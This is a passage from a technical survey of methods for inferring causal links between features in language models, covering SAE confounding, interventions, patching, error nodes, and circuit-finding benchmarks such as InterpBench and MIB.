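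They measured how strongly the best feature for each concept correlated with that concept's label on 1,007 test sentences, in which the concepts were uncorrelated. For the probes and one type of SAE, the results were stable up to a training correlation of 0.5 and got worse above that. SAEs trained on the differences between pairs of activations (SSAEs) were stable even at a correlation of 1. Some SAEs also reconstructed the test activations less well as the training correlation rose. For a TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, explained variance fell from 78% with no correlation to 73% with complete correlation.

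The features therefore depend on the text used to train the SAE, even though the network is the same. Retraining the SAE for each prompt set would mean comparing graphs with different nodes, so a change in a link could come from the SAE. This is why the test above uses one SAE throughout.

Correlations between concepts in the prompts can still distort a graph built from good features. If two features each track their own concept perfectly and the concepts have a correlation of 0.5 in the prompts, the features do too. Repeating selected sentences is a convenient way to create prompt sets for the invariance test, because it changes how often concepts occur together without changing the sentences. But it requires labels for the concepts, so it can only test causes the researcher already suspects.

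Mueller and colleagues also steered the best feature for each concept and used probes at the final layer to measure the change in every concept. They define selectivity as the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on the others, so a value below 1 means the side effects add up to more than the intended effect. The table shows the averages.

| SAE type | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
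|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Selectivity was low even when the training concepts were almost uncorrelated, and increasing the correlation did not consistently lower it. Correlated training text is therefore not the main source of these side effects, and balanced prompts would not guarantee that features have separate effects. The experiment covers only four concepts in artificial sentences. Also, the SSAEs came from the final layer and the other SAEs came from a middle layer, which may explain some of the differences between them.

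### Recording different components at different times

Changing the prompts can indicate that a cause is missing, but only recording that cause makes it possible to adjust for it. For circuits too large to record at once, the "shotgun" design of Soudry and colleagues records different subsets of neurons in turn, so that every pair is eventually recorded together. The covariance of neurons $i$ and $j$ then comes from the moments when both were recorded:

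$$\tilde\Sigma_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t O_{it}O_{jt}\,s_{it}s_{jt}}{\sum_t O_{it}O_{jt}} - \tilde m_i \tilde m_j$$

Here $s_{it}$ is 1 if neuron $i$ fires at time $t$, $O_{it}$ is 1 if the experimenter records that neuron at that time, and $\tilde m_i$ is its estimated firing rate. The method uses these covariances, and similar ones with a delay of one time step, to estimate all the connections jointly. A single scanner moving steadily across the tissue would never record distant neurons together. Recording random blocks solves this, as does using two scanners that move at different speeds.

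In a simulated network of 50 neurons, recording just two at a time for 5.5 hours gave estimated connection strengths that correlated at 0.84 with the true ones. The estimates had the wrong sign for only four of the 448 real connections. Connections were harder to recover in larger networks. With 1,000 neurons, the method detected 99.9% of excitatory connections of median strength when all the neurons were recorded at once, 34.9% when a fifth were recorded at a time, and 16.1% when a tenth were.

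The required recording time is proportional to $N/p^2$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $p$ is the fraction recorded at a time, so halving the fraction quadruples the time. If the goal is to find the inputs of a single neuron, recording that neuron constantly can reduce the requirement to roughly $1/p$.

The design can't remove the influence of neurons that are never recorded. The simulation with 1,000 neurons included another 200 that were never recorded, and they had little effect on the results. But Soudry and colleagues say that stronger common inputs may require hidden variables in the model.

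Shotgun recording is much easier in a language model, because the researcher can repeat the same computation. If memory allows recording only two of ten layers at a time, 45 passes cover every pair of layers. The assembled covariance matrix is then the same as if all ten had been recorded at once, so the method takes more computation but loses no data. Every pass should use the same prompts, since covariances from different samples may not form a valid matrix. But this only helps with components that someone can record, so more passes won't reveal a concept that is missing from every SAE.

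### Adding layers, positions and reconstruction error

Adding features from an earlier layer to the graph removes confounding only as far as those features capture the common cause. Recording all of that layer's activations, at every position, would account for every common cause in the prompt and in earlier layers, but adjusting for all these activations would leave no variation in later components, as explained earlier.

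Adding token positions is difficult because positions don't correspond between prompts. The previous token is easy to include, but the subject of a sentence may be three tokens back in one prompt and thirty in another. A column recording a feature's highest activation at any earlier position would cover both cases, but it would be a noisy measurement of what an attention head copied.

Reconstruction error is available wherever there is an SAE. Adding the whole error vector to the features would restore the full activation at that layer and position, but for GPT-2 this means 768 more variables with no clear meaning. Adding only its first few principal components is more practical. If a link then disappears, it probably came from something the SAE missed, although the researcher still doesn't know what. Common causes that act through other positions or arise in later layers can remain.

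Recording more components can also create false links, because adjusting for a shared effect makes its causes dependent. In the earlier FCI example, A and the hidden cause both affect B, and the hidden cause also affects C. A and C are independent, but they have a partial correlation of −0.32 in a precision matrix that includes B.

If adding a component to the graph removes the link between components A and B, and the new component comes before both, a common cause probably explains the link, unless A is nearly a copy of the new component. If the new component lies between A and B, A may still affect B through it. A link that remains may be spurious, because the enlarged graph can also omit a common cause.

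## Do interventions on components settle which links are causal?

Setting a component to a chosen value cuts it off from its causes, including any that were not recorded. Comparing the effect this has on a second component with the slope observed between the two without intervention therefore tests the link for confounding.

Suppose an earlier component X and a later component Y follow

$$X = U + H + \varepsilon_1, \qquad Y = 0.3X + H + \varepsilon_2$$

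where U, H and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1, and H is hidden. X has variance 3, and its covariance with Y is $0.3 \times 3 + 1 = 1.9$. Regressing Y on X therefore gives a slope of 1.9/3, or 0.63. Now suppose the researcher sets X to random values that have nothing to do with the prompt. This replaces the first equation and leaves the second as it was. X no longer carries any information about H, so the slope is 0.3, the true effect. The difference of 0.33 is due to confounding.

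This is easier in a network than in a laboratory, because rerunning the same prompt keeps H and both noise terms fixed. If the researcher adds one unit to X during the rerun, Y changes by exactly 0.3, so one prompt is enough to measure the effect, while the regression needs many.

### Comparing the two slopes

If X and Y are correlated but intervening on X doesn't change Y, the link from X to Y is spurious. If Y does change, but by a different amount than the regression predicts, X has a real effect on Y and there is probably a confounder as well. Discovery algorithms that accept interventional data apply the same principle to many links at once.

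The two slopes are comparable only if they include the same paths. Suppose X affects a recorded component M with strength 0.5, M affects Y with strength 0.4, and there are no other connections. Changing X by one unit changes Y by 0.2, but a regression of Y on both X and M gives X a coefficient of zero, even though nothing is confounded. Leaving M out of the regression, or holding M at its original value during the intervention, makes the slopes match.

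Equal slopes do not rule out confounding, because the biases from two hidden causes can cancel. If a second hidden variable raised X and lowered Y as strongly as H raises both, the regression would also give 0.3.

SAE features complicate interventions because the original network doesn't use their activations. To change a feature, the researcher has to change the activation vector, usually by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder direction. If an SAE then encodes the new vector, the activations of other features with overlapping directions may have changed too. The experiment therefore measures the effect of moving along a direction in activation space, which may differ from the effect of changing that one feature.

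### Why instruments are hard to find

Economists who can't intervene sometimes use an instrument, which is a variable that affects X, is independent of the hidden causes, and reaches Y only through X. In the example, U meets all three conditions. The ratio

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(U,Y)}{\text{Cov}(U,X)} = \frac{0.3}{1} = 0.3$$

recovers the true effect from observational data without any record of H.

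In a transformer, the natural candidates for U are components that come before X. They are unlikely to be independent of the hidden causes, because all components depend on the same prompt. They also rarely affect Y only through X. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the residual stream provides a path around every component.

Even a small direct effect of U on Y can make the estimate badly wrong. If that effect has strength 0.2, the ratio is 0.5 instead of 0.3. The error is larger when U affects X only weakly. If U affects X with strength 0.1 and Y directly with strength 0.05, the ratio is 0.8. Data on U, X and Y alone would not reveal either error.

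A researcher can create a valid instrument by adding a random amount to X, since the amount doesn't depend on the prompt and enters the network only at X. But this is an intervention, so natural instruments are mainly useful to someone who has stored activations and can't rerun the model.

### How far observation and intervention differ in language models

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared observational and interventional evidence for links from SAE features to a model's output. Researchers often pick features because they correlate with a behaviour, and then steer or ablate them to change it. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked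 23rd raised it to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how often the two kinds of evidence disagree.

They define the attribution of an intervention as its first-order effect. If $H$ now stands for the activations at one layer, $\Delta(H)$ for the change that the intervention makes to them, and $F$ for the standardised log-probability of the correct answer, the attribution is

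$$\alpha = E\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ gives the change in the output per small change in each coordinate, and one backward pass per prompt computes it.

Their first result is that observational data generally do not determine $\alpha$. If two prompts have activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $v$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $x_1 - x_2$, then adding $t\,v^\top(x - x_1)$ to $F$ leaves the output on both prompts unchanged but raises the effect of one unit of steering along $v$ by $t$. Since $t$ can be any number, data from the two prompts are compatible with any effect of steering along $v$. The same argument applies to more prompts whenever the average steering change lies outside the span of the differences between their activations. In the groups of at most eleven similar prompts that Guo and colleagues used, the part of a steering change outside this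 span had, in the median case, over 99.9% of the change's full length.

This result doesn't depend on a hidden variable, since $H$ contains the whole activation vector at every position after the first. The problem is that the prompts never vary the activations in the direction the intervention uses. A larger sample would cover more directions, and someone with the weights can avoid the problem altogether by computing the gradient.

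Their second result splits the gap between a regression and an intervention into three parts. A linear probe regresses the output on a feature's score, and multiplying its coefficient by the size of the change gives a predicted effect $\rho$. Then

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

Guo and colleagues give an example in which only one of the terms is nonzero for each:

| Term | Activations | Output | Intervention | Probe predicts | Attribution |
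|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual, $s$ | $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term, $c$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ always equal | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance, $e$ | $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

In the first row, the output is curved, so a straight line through the observed points has a different slope from the curve. In the third row, the change is largest on the prompt where the output is most sensitive, and an average slope misses this.

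The second row is a case of confounding. The output depends only on $x_2$, but $x_1$ predicts it because $x_1$ and $x_2$ always move together. The earlier example also fits here. If the activation vector consists of X and H, the omitted-variable term equals the regression's error of 0.33, and the other two terms are zero.

### The results on four models

Guo and colleagues tested one SAE for each of four models on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and another 1,755 to measure effects. The first three columns of numbers below are medians for steering, relative to the size of the probe's coefficient. The last two show how often each method correctly predicted the sign of the effect of ablating one feature.

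| Model | Attribution | Stein residual | Omitted-variable term | Sign correct, gradient | Sign correct, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 61% | 51% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 92% | 59% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 73% | 46% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 58% | 41% | 97% | 35% |

The gradient predicted the sign correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe scored below chance (50%) mainly because predictions of zero count as wrong, and it predicts zero for any feature that is inactive at the final token, the only one it uses. Probes that average over all positions rarely predict zero, but their predicted sign still differed from the attribution's in 16–54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

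They also steered the features with the largest probe coefficients, moving each by a quarter of a standard deviation. For all 380 combinations of feature and task, the attribution was closer to the actual effect than the coefficient was. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times too large.

At most part of this gap is confounding. The Stein residual, which comes from curvature, was typically larger than the omitted-variable term in all four models. The omitted-variable term also includes effects that a final-token probe misses when an ablation removes a feature at earlier positions, even if no common cause is involved. For GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the omitted-variable term at positions the probe didn't use was the largest part of the gap under ablation to zero, at 37–45% of the summed sizes of the terms. The omitted-variable term at the final position is closer to confounding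 in the sense used here, because it comes from other directions in the same activation vector that vary with the feature and affect the output.

Sampling error is also large with such small groups of prompts. In simulations, noise alone could not explain the typical gap between the two slopes, but when each feature-task combination was tested individually, the gap was significant for only 227 of 756 in the main analysis. A large gap is therefore a good reason to distrust the regression, but it doesn't measure how much a hidden common cause contributes.

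### Graphs built from patching and gradients

Since gradients predict small interventions well, they can also supply the edges of a graph. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this early on for SAE features. They start from pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a metric $m$ that compares the log-probabilities of "are" and "is". Patching replaces a node's value on one prompt with its value on the other while the rest of the network runs on the first prompt. The resulting change in $m$ is the node's indirect effect. Running a separate patch for each feature would take too long, so they approximate the effect of a node $a$ by

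$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute this approximation for every node. It was inaccurate in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the two values. They scored edges with a similar approximation and kept the nodes and edges that scored above a threshold.

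A shared cause can't create an edge in such a graph. In the example with X and Y, the derivative of Y with respect to X is 0.3 however strongly H affects both. If X had no direct effect on Y, the derivative would be zero and the edge would disappear. The choice of prompts still matters because it determines where the method evaluates the gradient.

On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The nodes included the SAE errors, which contained 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Much of the circuit therefore depended on something the features did not capture.

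The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues have largely succeeded this approach since 2025. They use transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Since attention patterns and normalisation divisors stay fixed, the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is simply

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all linear paths from $s$ to $t$. The edges into a feature add up to its input, so the graph accounts for all of it, including the part that comes from error nodes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to models that also process images, and an open-source library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the graphs and lets users set features to check them.

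An edge can include indirect effects as well as direct ones. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a reasoning model with the model it was trained from, and the edges in its graph include effects that pass through the original model's MLPs. The graph omits these intermediate steps so that it shows only what the additional training changed.

*DifFRACT* (2026) directly compared an attribution graph with graphs based on correlation, using sets of features from each to correct a colour prior in image generators. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, features chosen from the attribution graph corrected the prior more often than features chosen by co-activation and destroyed the object less often. They still destroyed about a third of the objects, so choosing features by their effects does not eliminate side effects.

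### What an error node can reveal

Error nodes reveal some hidden common causes. If the SAE or transcoder misses a concept that drives both A and B, the graph has an error node with edges to both. The error node doesn't identify the concept, but it keeps the graph from showing the concept's influence as a link between A and B.

A researcher could use these edges to measure the leak described in the first section. For each prompt, the graph gives the error node's contributions to A and B. If these contributions still vary together across many prompts after the researcher adjusts for the recorded features, something in the error is a common cause of A and B. If adjusting for the contributions removes a correlation between A and B, that common cause probably produced the correlation.

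If A affects B only through a concept that the transcoder misses, the graph contains no path from A to B, because error nodes have no incoming edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the errors are specific to one input, so the reconstructed model matches the original exactly only on that input. After an intervention, the real errors may change while those in the graph stay fixed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore check their graphs by perturbing features in the original model, and report that the results generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations. Better transcoders may not remove the problem entirely, since part of the error may be irreducible, as the forum post *what is the functional role of sae errors* suggests.

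### Effects that depend on other components

Even an unconfounded effect may hold only while the rest of the network is in a particular state. Vaidyanathan and colleagues study two standard ways to patch a component. "Noising" runs the network on a clean prompt and inserts the component's value from a corrupted prompt. "Denoising" does the reverse.

Suppose the output is the product of M, a component, and B, the rest of the network, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising M sets it to 0 on the clean prompt, which changes the output from 1 to 0, so M seems responsible for the whole output. Denoising M sets it to 1 on the corrupted prompt, which leaves the output at 0, so M seems to have no effect. The difference between the two effects is the interaction between M and B, which is zero if their effects add up.

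Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model must continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The output is the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. Their corrupted prompts contain no repeated name.

L9H9, a head that copies the correct name to the output, had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, at 2.58, but ranked only 12th by noising effect, at 0.29. In contrast, nine heads that help detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them ranked in the top 26 by denoising.

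The two rankings agreed much better when the prompts in a pair were similar. Their correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, but 0.51 for the name task described here and 0.15 for the same task in GPT-2 medium. Interactions were practically zero in 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, so a method that works on such models may not have been tested on this problem.

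This problem concerns what the effect means, not confounding. Both measurements compare two runs on the same prompt that differ only in the patched component, so both effects are real. To compare the intervention effect with an observed slope, the researcher should average it over the same ordinary prompts used in the regression.

Because components interact, their separate effects also do not sum to their combined effect. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

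### Compensation after ablation

Some heads contribute more when others are ablated. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the heads that normally copy the name, the noising effect of a backup head, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Another head, L11H2, went from harming performance (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble the main ones had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were ablated, so a head labeled as a backup doesn't necessarily compensate.

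Compensation can make a real link look spurious. If ablating A causes a backup to send B the same information, B hardly changes, although it normally depends on A. The measured total effect is correct, but it doesn't show whether B uses A when both are working. To test that, the researcher can hold the possible backups at their original values during the ablation, which leaves only the effects of A that don't pass through them.

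### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

A patch can also have an effect through a path that the network doesn't normally use. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem for patches along a single direction in activation space. A small network illustrates it. An input $x$ produces three hidden values and an output:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

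The output equals $x$ and gets this value only through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is dormant because it could affect the output but never varies.

Suppose a researcher patches the direction that raises $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. On a prompt with $x = 0$, patching in the value of $h_1 + h_2$ from a prompt with $x = 1$ adds one half to each. The output becomes $2 \times 0.5 + 0 = 1$, as if the direction carried $x$ to the output. But the patch took information from a value that the network ignores and sent it along a path that is normally inactive.

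Comparing the slopes doesn't reveal the error, because the observed slope of the output on $h_1 + h_2$ and the effect of the intervention are both 1. They agree because $h_3$ biases the regression by +1 and $h_1 - h_2$ biases it by −1, so the two sources of confounding cancel. This limit therefore involves both questions, since the effect of the patch is real but the natural correlation between the direction and the output exists only because $x$ drives both.

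Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2 small by searching for the patch with the strongest effect. They check a direction by removing the part that later weights map to zero and repeating the patch. In the small network, this leaves only $h_2$, which has the same value on every prompt, so the patch no longer has any effect.

In a reply published in 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues objected that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. Both sides accept that a patch can change the output, but they disagree about which explanations to reject. For a causal graph, it is safer to test the parts of a direction separately and check that each part varies on ordinary prompts. This check matters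 more for an optimised direction than for a single neuron, because the search can select any combination of parts that produces the desired effect.

### Unnatural activations

Setting a component to zero can produce a combination of activations that no prompt would. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, avoids this by changing the input until the chosen neurons become less active, then running the unchanged network on the new input.

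However, this brings confounding back, because a change in the input also changes the common causes. In the example with X and Y, the smallest change that lowers X by one unit lowers U, H and $\varepsilon_1$ by a third of a unit each. Y then falls by $0.3 + 0.33 = 0.63$, which equals the confounded regression slope.

Bleher's results fit this reading. In a small handcrafted network, the strongest edges connect two neurons in the first layer with one in a later layer, in both directions. The backward edges can't be causal in a feedforward network, so they must come from a shared dependence on the input. Bleher reasonably interprets the edges as evidence that the neurons jointly represent a feature, but the edges are not direct links. The structures found in untrained networks were also about as large as those in trained ones.

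There is therefore a trade-off between keeping activations natural and fully breaking a component's link to common causes. Small changes to a single component are a reasonable compromise, because they break this link without moving the activations far. The gradient also estimates effects most accurately for small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered features by five times their maximum activation, the actual effect differed from the attribution by more than half for 39–74% of the combinations they tested, depending on the model and how they chose the features.

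### How many interventions are needed?

Running the model with one component changed shows that component's effect on all later components for one prompt. Testing the features of a 131,000-feature SAE one at a time would take 131,000 runs per prompt, or 131 million for a thousand prompts. A backward pass gives the first-order effects of all earlier features on a single target, so gradients need much less compute when the researcher cares about only a few targets.

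Finding effects that appear only when several components change together takes far more tests. Bleher notes that testing every group of $N$ neurons for an effect on every other group requires on the order of $3^N$ tests, or 3.5 billion for 20 neurons. Limiting the tests to chains of at most $k+1$ neurons reduces this to about $N^{k+1}$. With 131,000 SAE features, testing every pair for an effect on a third feature would still require about $2 \times 10^{15}$ tests.

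A graph learned from observational data can shorten the list of candidate links. If the researcher tests only features with at least one edge to a later layer, a single intervention on each can check all of its outgoing edges. This removes false links but doesn't recover links that a hidden cause has masked, because those are missing from the graph. Computing gradients for a few important targets can find some of the masked links, since gradients don't depend on the correlations in the data.

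## How can a detector be tested, and what causes false alarms?

A detector is any procedure that attributes links in a learned graph to a hidden common cause. FCI marks these links with double-headed edges, and the invariance test flags links whose slopes change between prompt sets. A detector can miss a spurious link or raise a false alarm by flagging a link that has no hidden common cause. Researchers can count these errors only in a system whose true links they already know.

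### Simulated circuits with every neuron recorded

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, showed that false links can appear even when nothing is hidden. They simulated a ring of neurons in which the strength of each connection depends on the distance between the two neurons. One parameter scales the strength of all the connections without changing the wiring. Even with unlimited data from every neuron, the inference methods inferred connections between unconnected neurons whose activity was highly correlated. Medical Xpress reported in *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) that this happened when the connections were strong, and that a wide range of methods made the same error.

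Das and Fiete attribute the error to a mismatch between the circuit's real dynamics and the model used for inference. A model of the wrong form can't fully explain a correlation that runs through recorded neurons, and the unexplained remainder looks like a direct link. A detector could just as easily mistake that remainder for the effect of a hidden cause.

*Self-Supervised Discovery of Neural Circuits in Spatially Patterned Neural Responses* (Yoon, 2025) measured connectivity error in a similar ring of 100 neurons, all of them recorded. The best of three standard methods was a generalised linear model (GLM), which predicts each neuron's spikes from the past spikes of the others. Its error was about 0.24, where zero is perfect. A more flexible graph neural network had an error of 0.05 to 0.06 on the same data. Yoon then changed the wiring so that the neurons were less correlated, and the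 GLM's error fell to about 0.12.

According to *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, unrecorded activity that is correlated over time causes larger errors in strongly coupled systems. Large errors in such a system therefore don't show whether a hidden cause or a poor model is responsible.

These simulations are only a loose guide because a transformer's forward pass has no recurrent connections. But the same two conditions apply: SAE features are often strongly correlated, and most graph-learning methods fit a linear or pairwise model to a non-linear network.

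As a remedy, Das and Fiete propose suppressing the circuit's activity with a simple input and recording the circuit while it is still far from its usual state. They expect that, with enough of this data, even simple correlations could give better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary data. The nearest equivalent in a language model is adding random noise to the activations, which weakens the correlations that come from the prompts.

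### A microprocessor with known wiring

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and every connection is known. They ran three games, averaged the activity in five regions of the chip, and looked for links with conditional Granger causality. This method draws an arrow from X to Y if adding the past of X improves a prediction of Y made from the past of Y and of the other recorded signals.

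The method correctly found that the decoders affect the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator. In Donkey Kong, however, it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Jonas and Kording don't say what caused the spurious link. The chip's clock is one possible cause, because it paces the whole chip but was not one of the five signals. Adding the clock signal to the analysis would test this.

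The wiring was the same in all three games, but the learned graphs differed. A link that appears on only one set of prompts may therefore be real.

Jonas and Kording also disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it on. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. They warn against concluding that any of the 186 is a "Donkey Kong transistor", since transistors perform simple functions such as parts of an addition. For a graph of components, the list of true links should therefore come from each component's effect on other components, not from its effect on the model's final behaviour.

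### A recorded cause that looks hidden

A linear model can make a recorded common cause look hidden. Suppose that C is Gaussian with variance 1 and that

$$A = \max(0, C) + \varepsilon_A, \qquad B = \max(0, C) + \varepsilon_B$$

where the noise terms are independent with variance 0.1. C is the only cause that A and B share, and it is in the table. The variance of $\max(0,C)$ is 0.34, but a straight line in C explains only 0.25 of it. A and B share the remaining 0.09, so their partial correlation given C is 0.09/0.19, or about 0.48. With many components like A and B, the sparse-plus-low-rank method would count one hidden variable too many.

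The researcher can check for this by refitting the model with a more flexible function of the recorded variables and testing the residuals on new data. Here, adding a $\max(0,C)$ term reduces the partial correlation to zero. No function of C would remove a dependence that came from a hidden cause unrelated to C.

Plotting the average residual of A against C also helps. In this example the plot is U-shaped, because the fitted line is too high in the middle and too low at both ends. It would be flat if the model were linear and the hidden cause were unrelated to C.

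### Duplicate and split features

Two near-copies of an SAE feature stay strongly dependent after adjustment for every other feature. Neither can affect the other, since both are computed from the same activation vector, so a detector will report a hidden common cause. This is correct in the sense that both copies read the same direction of the vector, but no further concept is missing from the graph. The same happens when an SAE splits one quantity into several features, as with the tiles along PC1.

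The researcher can test this by replacing the group with a single number, such as the first principal component of the group's joint contribution to the reconstruction. (A circular concept such as the days of the week needs two numbers.) If this number predicts later components as well as the separate features do, the group probably represents one quantity. Features that merely share a hidden cause usually have different effects on later components, so merging them loses information. In the first section's example, grammatical gender and prices in euros both depend on whether the text is French, but no single number could replace both.

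A second check is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed. Each seed divides PC1 differently, so links between the features that tile it should not reappear between the same features. A link due to a hidden cause should reappear if both of its features have a match in the new SAE.

### The top-k rule

A short calculation gives the strength of the negative dependence that competition for the $k$ places in a TopK SAE creates. Suppose there are $m$ features and every set of $k$ is equally likely. Let $v$ be the variance of each feature's on-off state and $c$ the covariance of any two. The total number of active features never varies, so

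$$mv + m(m-1)c = 0, \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{m-1}$$

With thousands of features, this correlation is tiny. The partial correlation can be much larger, because the states of the other features reveal how many places are left. If the table contains $r$ of the $m$ features, the partial correlation of any two, given the rest of the table, is

$$-\frac{1}{m-r+1}$$

The table shows the result for an SAE with 3,072 features, the size that Delisle and Tan used for GPT-2.

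| Features recorded | Correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | −0.0003 | −0.0007 |
| 3,000 | −0.0003 | −0.014 |
| 3,062 | −0.0003 | −0.09 |
| 3,071 | −0.0003 | −0.5 |

The rule alone can therefore produce strong negative links between all pairs of features in a nearly complete table. Real features fire at different rates, which changes the numbers but doesn't remove the constraint.

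The sign check for filtered samples also works here. Under the top-k rule alone, the three pairwise covariances among any three features are all negative, so their product is negative, whereas a single hidden cause would make it positive.

A more direct check is to encode the same activations with the same SAE weights but replace the top-k rule with a fixed threshold for each feature, chosen to keep its firing rate the same. This removes links that came only from competition for the $k$ places, but links due to a hidden cause should remain because that cause affects the activations themselves.

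### Selecting tokens by their activations

Studying only the tokens on which the features of interest are active can make independent features look correlated. A researcher might select tokens this way because most features rarely fire. Suppose two independent features each fire on 10% of tokens, and the researcher keeps the 19% of tokens on which at least one fires. In this sample, if one feature is off, the other must be on, and the two have a correlation of −0.90. If each feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the correlation is $-(1-p)$, so the distortion is worst for rare features. The top-k rule distorts correlations in a similar way, as if the researcher had kept only the tokens with exactly $k$ active features.

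To check whether a dependence comes from how the tokens were selected, a researcher can repeat the analysis on randomly chosen tokens. If the features fire too rarely in that sample, the researcher can keep the selected tokens, add a random sample of the rest, and weight both groups to restore their original proportions. A dependence that exists only in the selected sample comes from the selection.

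If A comes before B, choosing tokens by the value of A alone doesn't bias the regression of B on A, provided that the regression has the right functional form, but choosing them by the value of B does.

### Transformers with known circuits

According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer. Researchers can instead build transformers whose circuits are known. They write a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr turns it into weights. Strict Interchange Intervention Training then trains a new transformer to keep the same circuit, but with weights more like those of ordinary models.

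*InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of 86 transformers trained in this way. ACDC, a circuit-finding method that removes edges with little effect on the output, found the true circuits in these transformers much better than subnetwork probing did. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a gradient-based method.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compare circuit-finding methods on ordinary models as well. They measure the faithfulness of a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ in a network $\mathcal{N}$ as

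$$f = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is a logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. One of their scores, CPR, is the area under $f$ as the circuit grows from no edges to all of them. Another, CMD, is the area between $f$ and 1, so lower is better.

They also trained one model with a known circuit for the indirect object task. On this model they report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. The table shows some of their results for this task.

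| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CMD, Gemma-2 2B | CMD, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

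Information flow routes is an observational method that draws an edge when one component's output closely resembles another's input. It matched the gradient-based method on the known circuit but did much worse on the ordinary models, and on Llama it was worse than random. The comparison is imperfect because the scores for the known circuit and the ordinary models measure different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) repeats a concern from earlier work that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers, and this result still supports that concern.

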